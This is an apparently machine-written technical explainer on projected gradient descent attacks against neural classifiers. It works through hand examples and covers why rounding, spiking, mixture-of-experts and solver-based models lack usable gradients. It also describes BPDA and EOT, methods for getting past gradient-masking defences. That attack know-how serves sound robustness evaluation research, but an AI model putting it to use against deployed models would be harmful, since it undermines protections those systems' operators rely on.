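# Projected gradient descent attacks and derivative-free attacks on non-differentiable neural models

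## How does a projected gradient descent attack work, and what must the model supply?

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack searches for inputs that a trained machine-learning model gets wrong. It starts with an input the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a cat, and alters it in small steps that follow the derivative of the model's error with respect to the input. After each step, the attack brings the photograph back within a preset limit on how much it can change, usually one so small that a person wouldn't notice the difference. Researchers use the attack mainly to test models. If a model still classifies the altered inputs correctly, they consider it robust, at least until someone finds a better attack.

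PGD depends on that derivative, which most neural networks can supply with little computation. But some models round their inputs or branch on a threshold, and others sit behind a web service that returns only an answer. PGD fails on such models or cannot start. Some alternative methods replace the non-smooth parts of the model with something smooth. Others come from derivative-free optimisation, a field about as old as electronic computing. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019) traces the field back to one of the earliest calculations on the MANIAC computer, published in 1952.

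### The vocabulary

Suppose the model is a classifier, which scores every class and predicts the one with the highest score. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example relative to an input x that the classifier gets right. An adversarial example is a changed input that the classifier gets wrong, that lies within a distance ε of x, and that is still a legal input, such as an image with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The perturbation set consists of all the inputs the attacker may try, which are the legal inputs within distance ε of x, whether or not they fool the model.

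For images the usual distances are L∞ and L2. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value. With ε = 8/255, a common setting, all the colour values in a photograph may shift at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, which allows one large change or many tiny ones. Both are crude models of what people fail to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used L∞ in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper from which the PGD attack descends, and left fuller notions of similarity to later work.

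The attacker also needs a number to optimize. This can be the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The attacker can instead use the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, which is negative when the model misclassifies the input.

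With two classes, raising the cross-entropy loss always lowers the margin, but with more classes it may not. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for two altered versions of one image in a ten-class problem. The version with the higher loss, 1.196, fails as an attack because the correct class still has the highest probability, 30.25%, followed by a wrong class at 20.24%. The version with the lower loss, 1.057, succeeds because one wrong class has a probability of 57.45% and the correct class has only 34.74%. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it doesn't reflect whether the remaining probability is concentrated on one wrong class or spread over all nine. The margin is 0.40 for the failed attack and −0.50 for the successful one, so it ranks them correctly.

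The input gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss (or of the margin) with respect to each input value, with the model's weights held fixed. Training instead holds the data fixed and differentiates with respect to the weights. Backpropagation computes both kinds of gradient by applying the chain rule at every layer, from output to input. An attacker who can load a model into ordinary training software can therefore use that software to compute the gradient needed for the attack.

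How much of this an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the most generous case, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and whatever else is necessary. This report calls that full access, though the common name is "white-box". An attacker with score access sees only the output scores, and one with label access sees only the final decision. Both must rely on queries, each of which is one run of the target model on an input the attacker chooses. The term "black-box" covers both of these weaker kinds of access. Royer (2026), in *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, uses it for a model available only through queries.

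Derivative-free optimisation searches for the highest or lowest value of a function using only the function's values. The function may have a derivative, but the method has no access to it.

### The attack, line by line

PGD developed from a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The method computes the input gradient once, then moves every input value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with several smaller ones and clipped the result to the same ε, as Carlini and Wagner describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Mądry and colleagues recognised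 the iterated method as projected gradient descent, the standard tool for large constrained optimisation problems, and ran it from many random starting points.

In outline the full procedure is this:

```
best ← x
for each restart:
    z ← x + random offset within the perturbation set
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, at z
        z ← Proj( z + α · sign(g) )
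        if z is a better attack than best:  best ← z
return best
```

The attack can start at x itself or at a random point near it. A random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks over the perturbation set, and the starting point determines which one the attack climbs.

The number α is the step size. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so every input value with a nonzero derivative moves by exactly α, however small that derivative is. This rule follows from the choice of distance. Tramèr and colleagues define the step direction as the move of unit size that raises the loss fastest, to first order. L∞ measures a move by its largest change to any single value, so changing every value by the same amount is no larger a move than changing one, and the best move is the sign vector. Under L2, the best move is the gradient divided by its own length.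 The attack raises the loss by descending on its negative, which is the "descent" in the name.

Proj replaces a point outside the perturbation set with the nearest point inside it. For L∞, it clips any input value that has moved more than ε from its original back to a distance of exactly ε. For L2, if the total displacement is longer than ε, it scales the whole displacement down to length ε. Both are one-line formulas, which is part of the reason these two distances are so popular. A final clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

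The evaluator restarts the attack from new random points and counts the attack as successful on an input if any run succeeds.

The last point of a run need not be its best, since a step can overshoot. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, reports that many existing implementations return the last point anyway. Keeping the best point takes almost no extra computation, because the forward run that begins each step already yields the scores at the current point. The case from Liu and colleagues suggests that an input that changes the class should rank above any input that does not, whatever their losses.

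Repeating the step can make the attack much stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using examples from the one-step method as a defence. The network was 95.1% accurate against the one-step attack but 0.0% accurate against seven steps of PGD. It had learned to handle only the points in the perturbation set that one big step reaches.

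Restarts add less and take more computation. On the same team's MNIST network, which was trained on PGD examples to resist attack, a single run of 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy, and a single run of 100 steps left 91.8%. Twenty runs of 40 steps, or 800 steps in all, left 90.4%, and 20 runs of 100 steps left 89.3%. The gains shrink quickly. When the team started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the runs ended at local maxima of the loss that were far apart but had nearly equal values, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does.

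The conjecture has held up only in part. Croce and Hein criticized the fixed step size because the loss levels off after a few iterations and plain PGD does not adjust. Their Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε. At set iterations, it checks whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective. If not, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. It also halves the step when the best value has stopped improving. Over 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, the strongest common fixed-step version (with momentum and α = ε/4) left an average accuracy of 54.84% when maximizing cross-entropy, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD. Switching the fixed-step attack from cross-entropy to the margin lowered its figure to 50.42%, so at least on those models, the choice of objective mattered more than the step-size rule.

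None of this has displaced PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, and Liu and colleagues, who set out to beat it, grant that PGD and Auto-PGD have become a nearly universal benchmark. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical current configuration of 20 steps of size ε/4, with random starts and three restarts, and keeps the worst result for each input. The 20 steps add up to 5ε of movement per input value, enough to cross the perturbation set, which is 2ε wide, and come back.

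### A worked example with two inputs

A model with two input values is small enough to follow by hand. Let the score of the correct class be 2·x1 and the score of the only other class be x2 + 0.6. The margin is then

m = 2·x1 − x2 − 0.6.

The original input is (0.5, 0.3), where m = 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.10, so the model is right by a small margin. The attacker may change each value by at most ε = 0.1, so the perturbation set is a square from 0.4 to 0.6 in x1 and from 0.2 to 0.4 in x2. The step size is α = 0.03, and the attack starts at the original input, without a random offset.

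The gradient of the margin is (2, −1) everywhere. Raising the loss means lowering the margin, so the sign vector for the attack is (−1, +1). Each full step decreases x1 by 0.03 and increases x2 by 0.03, which lowers the margin by 0.03 × (2 + 1) = 0.09.

| Step | x1 | x2 | Margin | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.644 | right |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.688 | right |
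| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.08 | 0.734 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.39 | −0.17 | 0.782 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.798 | wrong |

The class flips at step 2, and an attacker who wants only an error can stop there. If the attack goes on, step 4 would land on (0.38, 0.42), outside the square, so the projection acts for the first time and clips both values to 0.4. Every further step from that corner leaves the square, and the projection returns it to the corner. The lowest margin the attack can reach is therefore −0.20, which is also the lowest in the whole square. For a linear model, the best attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the one-step method would have gone straight to the corner. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression, where their method is exact.

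An L2 limit of the same size would replace the square with a circle that excludes its corners. The point (0.38, 0.42) lies about 0.17 from the original, so the L2 projection would multiply the displacement by 0.59 and return roughly (0.43, 0.37). Inside the circle, the margin can fall no lower than 0.10 − 0.1 × √5, or about −0.12.

The number of steps before the first error, two in this case, can help distinguish models by robustness. Durgule recorded it for small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Models with substantially different robustness had average loss curves that looked similar under attack, but the step at which each input first failed separated them more clearly.

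In this example, a quarter of the square consists of adversarial examples, so an attacker could find one in about four random guesses without a gradient. Random guessing is less effective when the model has more inputs. Suppose a linear model has n inputs with weights of equal size w. Moving every input by ε in the right direction changes the margin by ε·w·n. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and typically total ε·w·√n. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values, so moving them all in the right direction has about 55 times the effect of moving them randomly. Goodfellow and colleagues trace the weakness of neural networks to this accumulation of many tiny effects. This is also why the gradient is valuable to an attacker, since it gives the correct directions for all 3,072 inputs at once.

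### What a step costs

Each step takes one forward pass, which runs the model on the current input, and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The number of passes does not depend on the number of input values, though a larger image makes each pass slower.

Larson and colleagues note that automatic differentiation, the general technique behind backpropagation, produces derivative code that requires an amount of computation comparable to that of the function itself. The gradient can also be estimated by changing each input value slightly in turn and measuring how the score changes, but this takes at least one extra run per value, or thousands of runs for a single gradient of a CIFAR-10 image.

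Durgule's configuration of 20 steps and three restarts uses 60 forward and 60 backward passes per image, plus a final forward pass in each run to check the result. Published query counts for such attacks depend on whether backward passes are included. Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes as separate queries, which gives 120 queries for the 60 steps, whereas counting only forward passes gives 60. They introduced a common budget because earlier comparisons had let some attacks use more passes than others. Limiting iterations does not solve this problem when one method makes two calls per iteration and another makes several.

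An attacker who has a good gradient should use it. The thesis *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) states that derivative-free methods are very unlikely to do better when derivatives, or good approximations of them, are practical to compute. Tramèr and colleagues had full access to every defence they studied, yet they sometimes did better with attacks that use only scores or labels. This is consistent with the thesis, because in those cases the loss was difficult to differentiate, so the available gradient was not a good one.

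### What the model must supply

PGD needs a gradient with respect to the input that exists almost everywhere in the perturbation set and predicts the effect of a finite-sized step. "Almost everywhere" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a point drawn at random from the set has probability zero of being one.

The most important requirement is that the gradient predict how the loss will change. To first order, a sign step of size α should raise the loss by α times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the worked example, the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.09, and the prediction is exact because the model is linear. In a real network the prediction is only approximate, but PGD tolerates a good deal of error because it uses only the gradient's signs and recomputes the gradient after every step. It fails, however, when the gradient is unrelated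 to how the loss actually changes. A staircase function, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, even though its height changes from one step to the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, classified the ways in which a gradient can be wrong, random or vanishingly small, and found that seven of the nine defences they examined relied on such gradients.

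Strictly speaking, most ordinary neural networks are not differentiable everywhere, because they contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and it has no derivative at exactly zero, where its graph has a kink. A large network has many such kinks.

Kinks do little harm to PGD. In one dimension, the output of a ReLU doesn't jump at the kink; only its slope changes. If a step crosses the kink, the predicted output is off by the change in slope times the distance traveled past the kink. This error is small when the step is small, and PGD computes the new slope before the next step. A ReLU network is in effect many linear models like the one in the worked example, joined at their edges, and PGD moves from one to another.

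An attack may land on a kink, a point where the derivative does not exist. Mądry and colleagues, writing about the gradients used for training, were nearly right to conclude that this never happens in practice, but their reason, that such points have measure zero, is not sufficient. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives counterexamples. One combines a function that returns ½ for every input with a ReLU shifted so that its kink is at ½. Every input then lands on the kink, even though the kink is a single point. The combined function is constant, so its true derivative is zero everywhere, but the chain rule requires the ReLU's slope at the kink, which does not exist.

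The practice works because of a stronger property than having few kinks. Lee and colleagues define a class of functions made of analytic pieces (pieces that a power series describes) whose boundaries are also analytic, and this class includes nearly everything in deep learning. They prove that, for these functions, the derivatives that automatic differentiation essentially computes match the true ones at almost all inputs. The result is also correct in their two-part example, because the software puts in some number for the missing slope and the chain rule multiplies it by the slope of the constant part, which is zero.

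The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether gradients change when software assigns the kink a slope of 1 instead of the usual 0. The experiment used 1,000 random sets of weights for a small network and ran each on the MNIST images. In 64-bit arithmetic, the choice of slope never changed a gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default in common software libraries, it changed at least one gradient for about 40% of the weight sets, and in 16-bit arithmetic it did so for all of them. Rounding turns very small numbers into exact zeros, so values land on the kink more often than they would in exact arithmetic.

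These were gradients with respect to weights during training, so the result applies to attacks only by analogy. An odd gradient would probably do less damage in an attack, because it spoils only one step out of twenty and the next step starts from a fresh gradient. In training, a single odd gradient can make two otherwise identical runs diverge permanently. An evaluator can check for an effect by repeating the attack in 64-bit arithmetic and comparing the results.

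Papers that use PGD seldom state the requirement, since standard image classifiers are understood to meet it, but it needs stating for less standard models. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) used variants of PGD against networks that judge whether a logical formula can be true or that look for the shortest route through a set of points. They "assume the model to be differentiable w.r.t. its inputs". Taken literally, this is stricter than PGD needs, as the ReLU case shows, and it omits the condition about finite steps. They expected the assumption to cause no difficulty because most neural solvers of this kind are graph neural networks, which pass numerical messages between connected points. For models that break the assumption, they recommend derivative-free optimisation and cite an attack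 on graph networks that Runze Yang and Teng Long published in 2021.

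## Why do some models have no usable gradient?

An attacker may have no usable gradient for three reasons, each of which can occur without the others. The derivative may be zero or undefined. It may exist but point in directions that barely raise the loss. Or it may be useful, but the attacker can't compute it because someone else holds the model. The terms "non-differentiable" and "black-box" don't clearly separate these cases. An attacker who has the full code of a decision tree still has no slope to follow. A network behind a web service may be as smooth as the linear model in the worked example, but only its owner can differentiate it.

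If a model is smooth but its internals are hidden, an attacker who can see its scores can still estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input. This usually fails on a decision tree because small changes leave the score exactly the same.

### Rounding the worked example

Suppose the linear model from the worked example rounds each input value to the nearest 0.25 before computing its scores. The original input (0.5, 0.3) becomes (0.5, 0.25), and the margin is 1.0 − 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.15, slightly larger than before. A small change to either value doesn't alter the rounded input, so the margin stays at 0.15 and its gradient is (0, 0). The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves. The evaluator may not notice, because PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, gives rounding a derivative of zero without raising an error.

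Yet the perturbation set contains adversarial examples. The model rounds the point (0.5, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.10. Input x1 rounds to 0.5 everywhere in the square, while x2 rounds to 0.25 below 0.375 and to 0.5 above it. The margin is therefore 0.15 on seven eighths of the square and −0.10 on the remaining eighth. Rounding has reduced the share of adversarial examples from a quarter to an eighth, but some remain, so the stalled attack is not evidence of robustness.

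The margin begins to drop 0.075 above the starting value of x2, or two and a half PGD steps away. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, and here the margin is flat around the starting point. A random start would land in the adversarial region one time in eight, but only by chance.

### Flat steps inside networks

Many deployed models round their numbers to save memory and energy, a practice called quantisation. If only the weights are rounded, the model can still be smooth in its input, because the weights are constants during an attack. If the model also rounds the intermediate values it computes on each run, its output changes in steps as the input changes. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models that run on local devices, warns that heavily quantised networks appear to resist simple gradient attacks for this reason.

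That warning does not apply to every quantised network. *AERIAL* (2026) tested 8-bit networks that classify electrical recordings of the brain. Attacks computed on two quantised versions of one network lowered their accuracy to 22.57% and 22.52%. Attacks computed on the full-precision original and then applied to the quantised versions lowered accuracy almost as much, to 22.78% and 22.70%. For one of the versions, the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The exact derivative of rounding is zero, so the software that simulated the 8-bit arithmetic presumably used a different derivative. Whether a quantised model has a usable gradient can thus depend on how its software handles the backward pass.

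Choosing the nearest item from a list produces the same flatness. A discrete image tokenizer turns a picture into a sequence of codes, which a larger model reads much as it reads words. Its encoder, an ordinary neural network, produces a list of vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each one with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. This operation is called argmin (or argmax, if the software ranks by similarity). Every vector in the cell around a codebook entry gives the same code, so the derivative of this step is zero inside each cell. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) list Chameleon, Unified-IO and several other multimodal models that use such tokenizers. The flat step did not protect the tokenizers they attacked. With changes of at most 2/255 per colour value, the accuracy of a classifier built on the tokenizer UniTok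 fell from 99.2% to 0.0% on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes.

The encoder in front of the codebook is differentiable, so an attacker can follow its gradient and push the vectors out of their cells. But pushing a vector just into the next cell may do little harm. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, compared two attacks. The first gained nothing from pushing a vector further once its code had changed, while the second kept pushing. Both changed about 99% of the codes of MedITok, a tokenizer for medical images. The researchers measured the damage by a classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. The first attack lowered the AUC from 0.919 to 0.868, and the second lowered it to 0.239. The difference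 between the attacks was smaller for UniTok and slight for a third tokenizer.

These results suggest that neighbouring codes in MedITok often mean nearly the same thing, so moving between them is like climbing a staircase whose many small steps follow an overall slope. The rounded worked example has only one step within reach, and that step changes the answer.

Each neuron in a spiking neural network accumulates its input and outputs 1 when the total passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this step function is zero on both sides of the threshold and infinite at it. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the resulting vanishing gradients make robustness tests based on gradient descent unreliable. Developers train these networks by replacing the step with a smooth curve when they compute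 derivatives, and attackers can do the same. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a one-step gradient attack reduced an undefended spiking network's accuracy to 5.92%.

Researchers have proposed spiking designs mainly to save energy, and some are now large. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) describes two earlier language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, that use spiking codes. The larger one also uses a mixture of experts, which adds another discontinuous operation, top-k selection.

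In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router scores sub-networks, called experts, for each input. The model runs only the k highest-scoring experts and adds their outputs, using weights that depend on the scores. Developers of leading language and vision models now use this design widely, according to *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The output is smooth as long as the same k experts remain in use, but it jumps when another expert replaces one of them in the top k.

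When one expert replaces another, their scores are equal, so the new expert gets the same weight as the old one. The output therefore jumps by that weight times the difference between the two experts' outputs. Since the replaced expert had the lowest score of the k in use, its weight is at most 1/k. With k = 1, the whole output switches from one expert to the other.

This break is more serious than the kink of a ReLU, but it leaves PGD a much more useful gradient than rounding does. Between swaps, the gradient is correct and usually not zero, but it omits the effect of changing experts. *ProbMoE* (2026) splits the derivative with respect to the router's scores into a part that passes through the weights of the chosen experts and a part that passes through the choice itself. Standard backpropagation computes only the first part.

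An attack can still cross a boundary by accident. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that an input drifting at random will almost surely reach a boundary, and that the first one it reaches will be a tie between just two experts. They do not show that an attacker could steer an input towards a harmful swap.

### Inputs that cannot change by a small amount

Sometimes the model is smooth but its valid inputs are discrete. NeuroSAT, the network for logical formulas that Geisler and colleagues attacked, takes each formula as a graph, in which an edge connects a variable or its negation to each clause that contains it. The network can process an edge of strength 0.03, and the gradient there is usable. But no formula corresponds to that input, because a clause either contains a given variable or does not.

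Text raises the same difficulty. A language model looks up a vector for each word or word fragment, and it is differentiable with respect to those vectors. A PGD step changes a vector slightly, and the result almost always matches no real word. Replacing it with the vector of the nearest real word can move it far in a different direction, where the gradient may no longer predict the loss.

Trying every combination of edge changes is rarely practical. A formula with 40 variables and 200 clauses has 80 × 200 = 16,000 possible edges, and there are about 9 × 10^18 ways to choose five of them to change. The gradient can still help identify promising edges. Geisler and colleagues let edges take values between 0 and 1 during the attack (a relaxation), then converted the result back into a real formula.

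### Components that are not neural networks

A decision tree compares one input value at a time with a threshold and gives a fixed answer at the end of each path. Within the worked example's square, the rounded model behaves exactly like a tree that only tests whether x2 exceeds 0.375. Adding more trees adds steps, but the output is still constant between them.

Other models run a conventional algorithm after the network. In ConvTSP, a route-finding model, a network assigns each possible edge a probability of belonging to the best route, and a search procedure uses these probabilities to build a route. Small changes in the probabilities don't alter the route unless they change which choice ranks higher. Geisler and colleagues wanted to maximize the route's excess length but found it hard to backpropagate through the search, so they instead maximized the error in the edge probabilities, which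 required differentiating only the network.

The classifier OTAD goes further and solves an optimization problem for every prediction. Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *OTAD*, begin with a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to the values it receives. During training they penalize large corrections. This pushes the network towards an optimal transport map, which moves one set of points onto another with the least total squared distance. Under suitable conditions such a map is locally Lipschitz almost everywhere, meaning that a small change in the input can produce only a proportionately small change in the output. The trained network need not have this property for new inputs, so OTAD keeps its outputs for the training examples, called features, and predicts in a different way:

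1. It finds the nearest training examples to the new input, typically ten.
2. It looks for a smooth convex function whose gradient at each of those examples equals the stored feature. If the smoothness limits make this impossible, it relaxes them.
3. It solves a second problem, with quadratic constraints, to find a feature for the new input that is consistent with such a function.
4. A linear classifier turns that feature into a class.

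Gai and colleagues solved these problems with MOSEK, a commercial optimization program, and they state that the output cannot be differentiated directly with respect to the input. This is partly a limitation of the software, because the solution of a convex problem often has a derivative with respect to the numbers that define the problem, and a different solver might supply it. The search for neighbours is a harder obstacle because it is another top-k selection and can change abruptly. The solver also makes predictions slow. A version with a transformer in place of the residual network took 1.96 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 11.18 seconds on the much larger ImageNet collection.

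On MNIST, with an L2 limit of 3, PGD with a substitute gradient left OTAD with 94.7% accuracy. Square Attack, a random search that uses only output scores, left it with 41.6% after 2,000 queries. The substitute gradient was evidently a poor approximation of how the real model responds to input changes.

The researchers gave reasonable evidence that OTAD does more than hide its gradient. They trained a second transformer to imitate the solver, which made that part of the model differentiable and cut the time per CIFAR-10 image to 0.0046 seconds. Under PGD with an L2 limit of 0.5, this version kept 85.8% accuracy, compared with 86.1% with the solver. It also held up well against a standard set of stronger attacks. They concluded that the missing gradient was not the main source of OTAD's robustness.

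But the most damaging attack bypassed the solver. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate version of OTAD used a small residual network to find the training images most similar to the input. Running PGD on that network alone reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 9.5%, because it made OTAD select the wrong neighbours and the solver then interpolated between the wrong features. An attacker looking for a gradient through the whole model would have missed this attack, even though the residual network had a usable gradient.

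### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

Athalye and colleagues named three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. They call all three obfuscated gradients, a special case of gradient masking. In their usage, a gradient is obfuscated when the defence's design necessarily makes it unhelpful. Gradient masking also covers networks that learn during training to have gradients that point the wrong way.

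A shattered gradient is nonexistent or incorrect. Rounding, decision trees and OTAD's solver all produce shattered gradients, as does thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and the code stays the same until the value crosses a threshold. Numerical errors can also shatter a gradient.

A function that is smooth everywhere can also lack a usable gradient. Suppose the margin in the original worked example had an extra term, 0.01 × sin(1000·x2). This term changes the margin by at most 0.01, but it changes the slope with respect to x2 by up to 10 in either direction, which is much larger than the original slope of −1. At about 47% of positions, the derivative would have the wrong sign, so an attack that followed it would move x2 the wrong way. The gradient exists and is mathematically exact, but it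 is almost no guide to the effect of a step of 0.03.

Some training methods also produce a misleading gradient. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) studied networks that learn by sending errors back through random matrices instead of through their own weights. The error signals that reach the input work for training but can be ineffective for an attack. Because the problem is in how the software computes the gradient, an attacker can do better by computing it another way.

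A stochastic gradient comes from a model that makes random choices at prediction time. One defence from 2018 enlarged each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, giving 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. A gradient computed for one combination is correct for that combination, but the model will probably use another on its next run. The attacker needs the gradient of the average loss over all the combinations and can estimate it by averaging the gradients from several runs. Athalye and colleagues used this kind of averaging to reduce the defended model's accuracy to 0.0%, although the defence's creators had called an attack over so many combinations computationally impossible.

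Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive stages. If each of 100 stages multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. PixelDefend, a defence that uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby, has this problem because it repeats a neural-network calculation many times. The PixelDefend paper dismissed attacks on the complete system partly because of vanishing gradients.

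The L∞ version of PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient is not a problem in itself. The attack loses its direction when rounding errors overwhelm the gradient or when it becomes too small for the computer to represent. If each stage multiplies the gradient by 0.9, a 32-bit value shrinks to exactly zero after roughly a thousand stages.

### Gradients the attacker cannot see

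An attacker may be unable to compute the gradient of even a completely smooth model if its weights are secret. Athalye and colleagues' three kinds of obfuscated gradient do not include this case, because they gave the attacker full access to each defence except for its random choices at prediction time. They note that in other settings a defender might keep secrets such as the architecture, weights, training algorithm or training data. In their view, a credible test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries, but the weights can stay secret.

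An attacker who has a spiking network's weights may still lack the smooth curve that replaced the spike during training. The curve has no effect on predictions, so a developer can release a working model without it. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* treats the missing curve as an obstacle to attacks. An attacker can choose another curve, however, and the original may not be the best one. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the training curve can produce an ineffective attack, and it evaluates each network with several curves.

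## Can a differentiable stand-in replace the missing gradient?

A differentiable stand-in can often replace the missing gradient if the attacker knows the model's internals. The stand-in is a smooth function that behaves roughly like the model, and the attacker uses its gradient to guide an attack on the real one. It may replace a single component, the input format or the whole model. This takes little compute because one backward pass shows which way to change every input value. But if those directions are wrong, the attack fails and the model looks robust when it isn't.

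### The real component forwards, a stand-in backwards

Athalye and colleagues introduced the best-known method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in 2018. Suppose a model passes its input x through a component g with no usable derivative, and then through an ordinary network f. One step of the attack works like this:

1. Run the real model forwards, computing g(x) and then f(g(x)).
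2. Backpropagate through f as usual, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x).
3. Carry that gradient back to x using the derivative of a smooth function that resembles g.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step.

Many defensive components, such as noise filters, change their input only slightly. The simplest smooth function that resembles them is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is 1, so step 3 copies the gradient. This special case is the straight-through rule, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2013 for training networks.

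In the rounded version of the worked example, PGD never changes the input because the derivative of rounding is zero. If the backward pass uses the identity as a stand-in for rounding, the gradient of the margin is (2, −1) again, so each step lowers x1 by 0.03 and raises x2 by 0.03.

| Step | x1 | x2 | Rounded input | Margin | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.15 | right |
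| 1 | 0.47 | 0.33 | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.15 | right |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.15 | right |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.39 | (0.50, 0.50) | −0.10 | wrong |

The class flips at step 3 only because x2 changed. Half of the attack's direction is lowering x1, which has no effect because x1 rounds to 0.5 everywhere in the square.

The wasted movement is harmless under an L∞ limit, which bounds the change to each input value separately. But an L2 limit of 0.1 bounds the combined change to both values, and following the stand-in's gradient uses most of it on x1, which has the larger weight. The attack ends at about (0.41, 0.34), where the margin is still 0.15, even though there are adversarial examples within the limit, such as (0.5, 0.4).

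The example also shows why the forward pass should use the real component. Replacing rounding with the identity in both passes would mean attacking the unrounded model, which is already wrong at step 2, at (0.44, 0.36), where the real model is still right. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the component in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. Even with the real component in the forward pass, BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD, because each step uses an approximate gradient.

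The stand-in can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit with a ramp that starts to rise when the colour value passes that digit's threshold. A network defended only by this encoding had kept 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 under an attack that the encoding's designers built for it, but BPDA reduced that to 0%.

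### Averaging over random components

If a component makes random choices, the attacker can average the gradients from several runs at each step, as Athalye and colleagues did against the defence that randomly resized images. This technique, called expectation over transformation (EOT), works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. They also used it against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off neurons at random and was originally tested with only a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031.

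The averaging multiplies the computation, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 samples per step takes 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes for each image. Randomness also makes the result harder to measure, because the same altered image may fool the model on one run and not on the next. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) repeated one evaluation three times on the same 60 images. When they ran the defence once per altered image, its accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 runs per image, the three figures were 55%, 57% and 58%.

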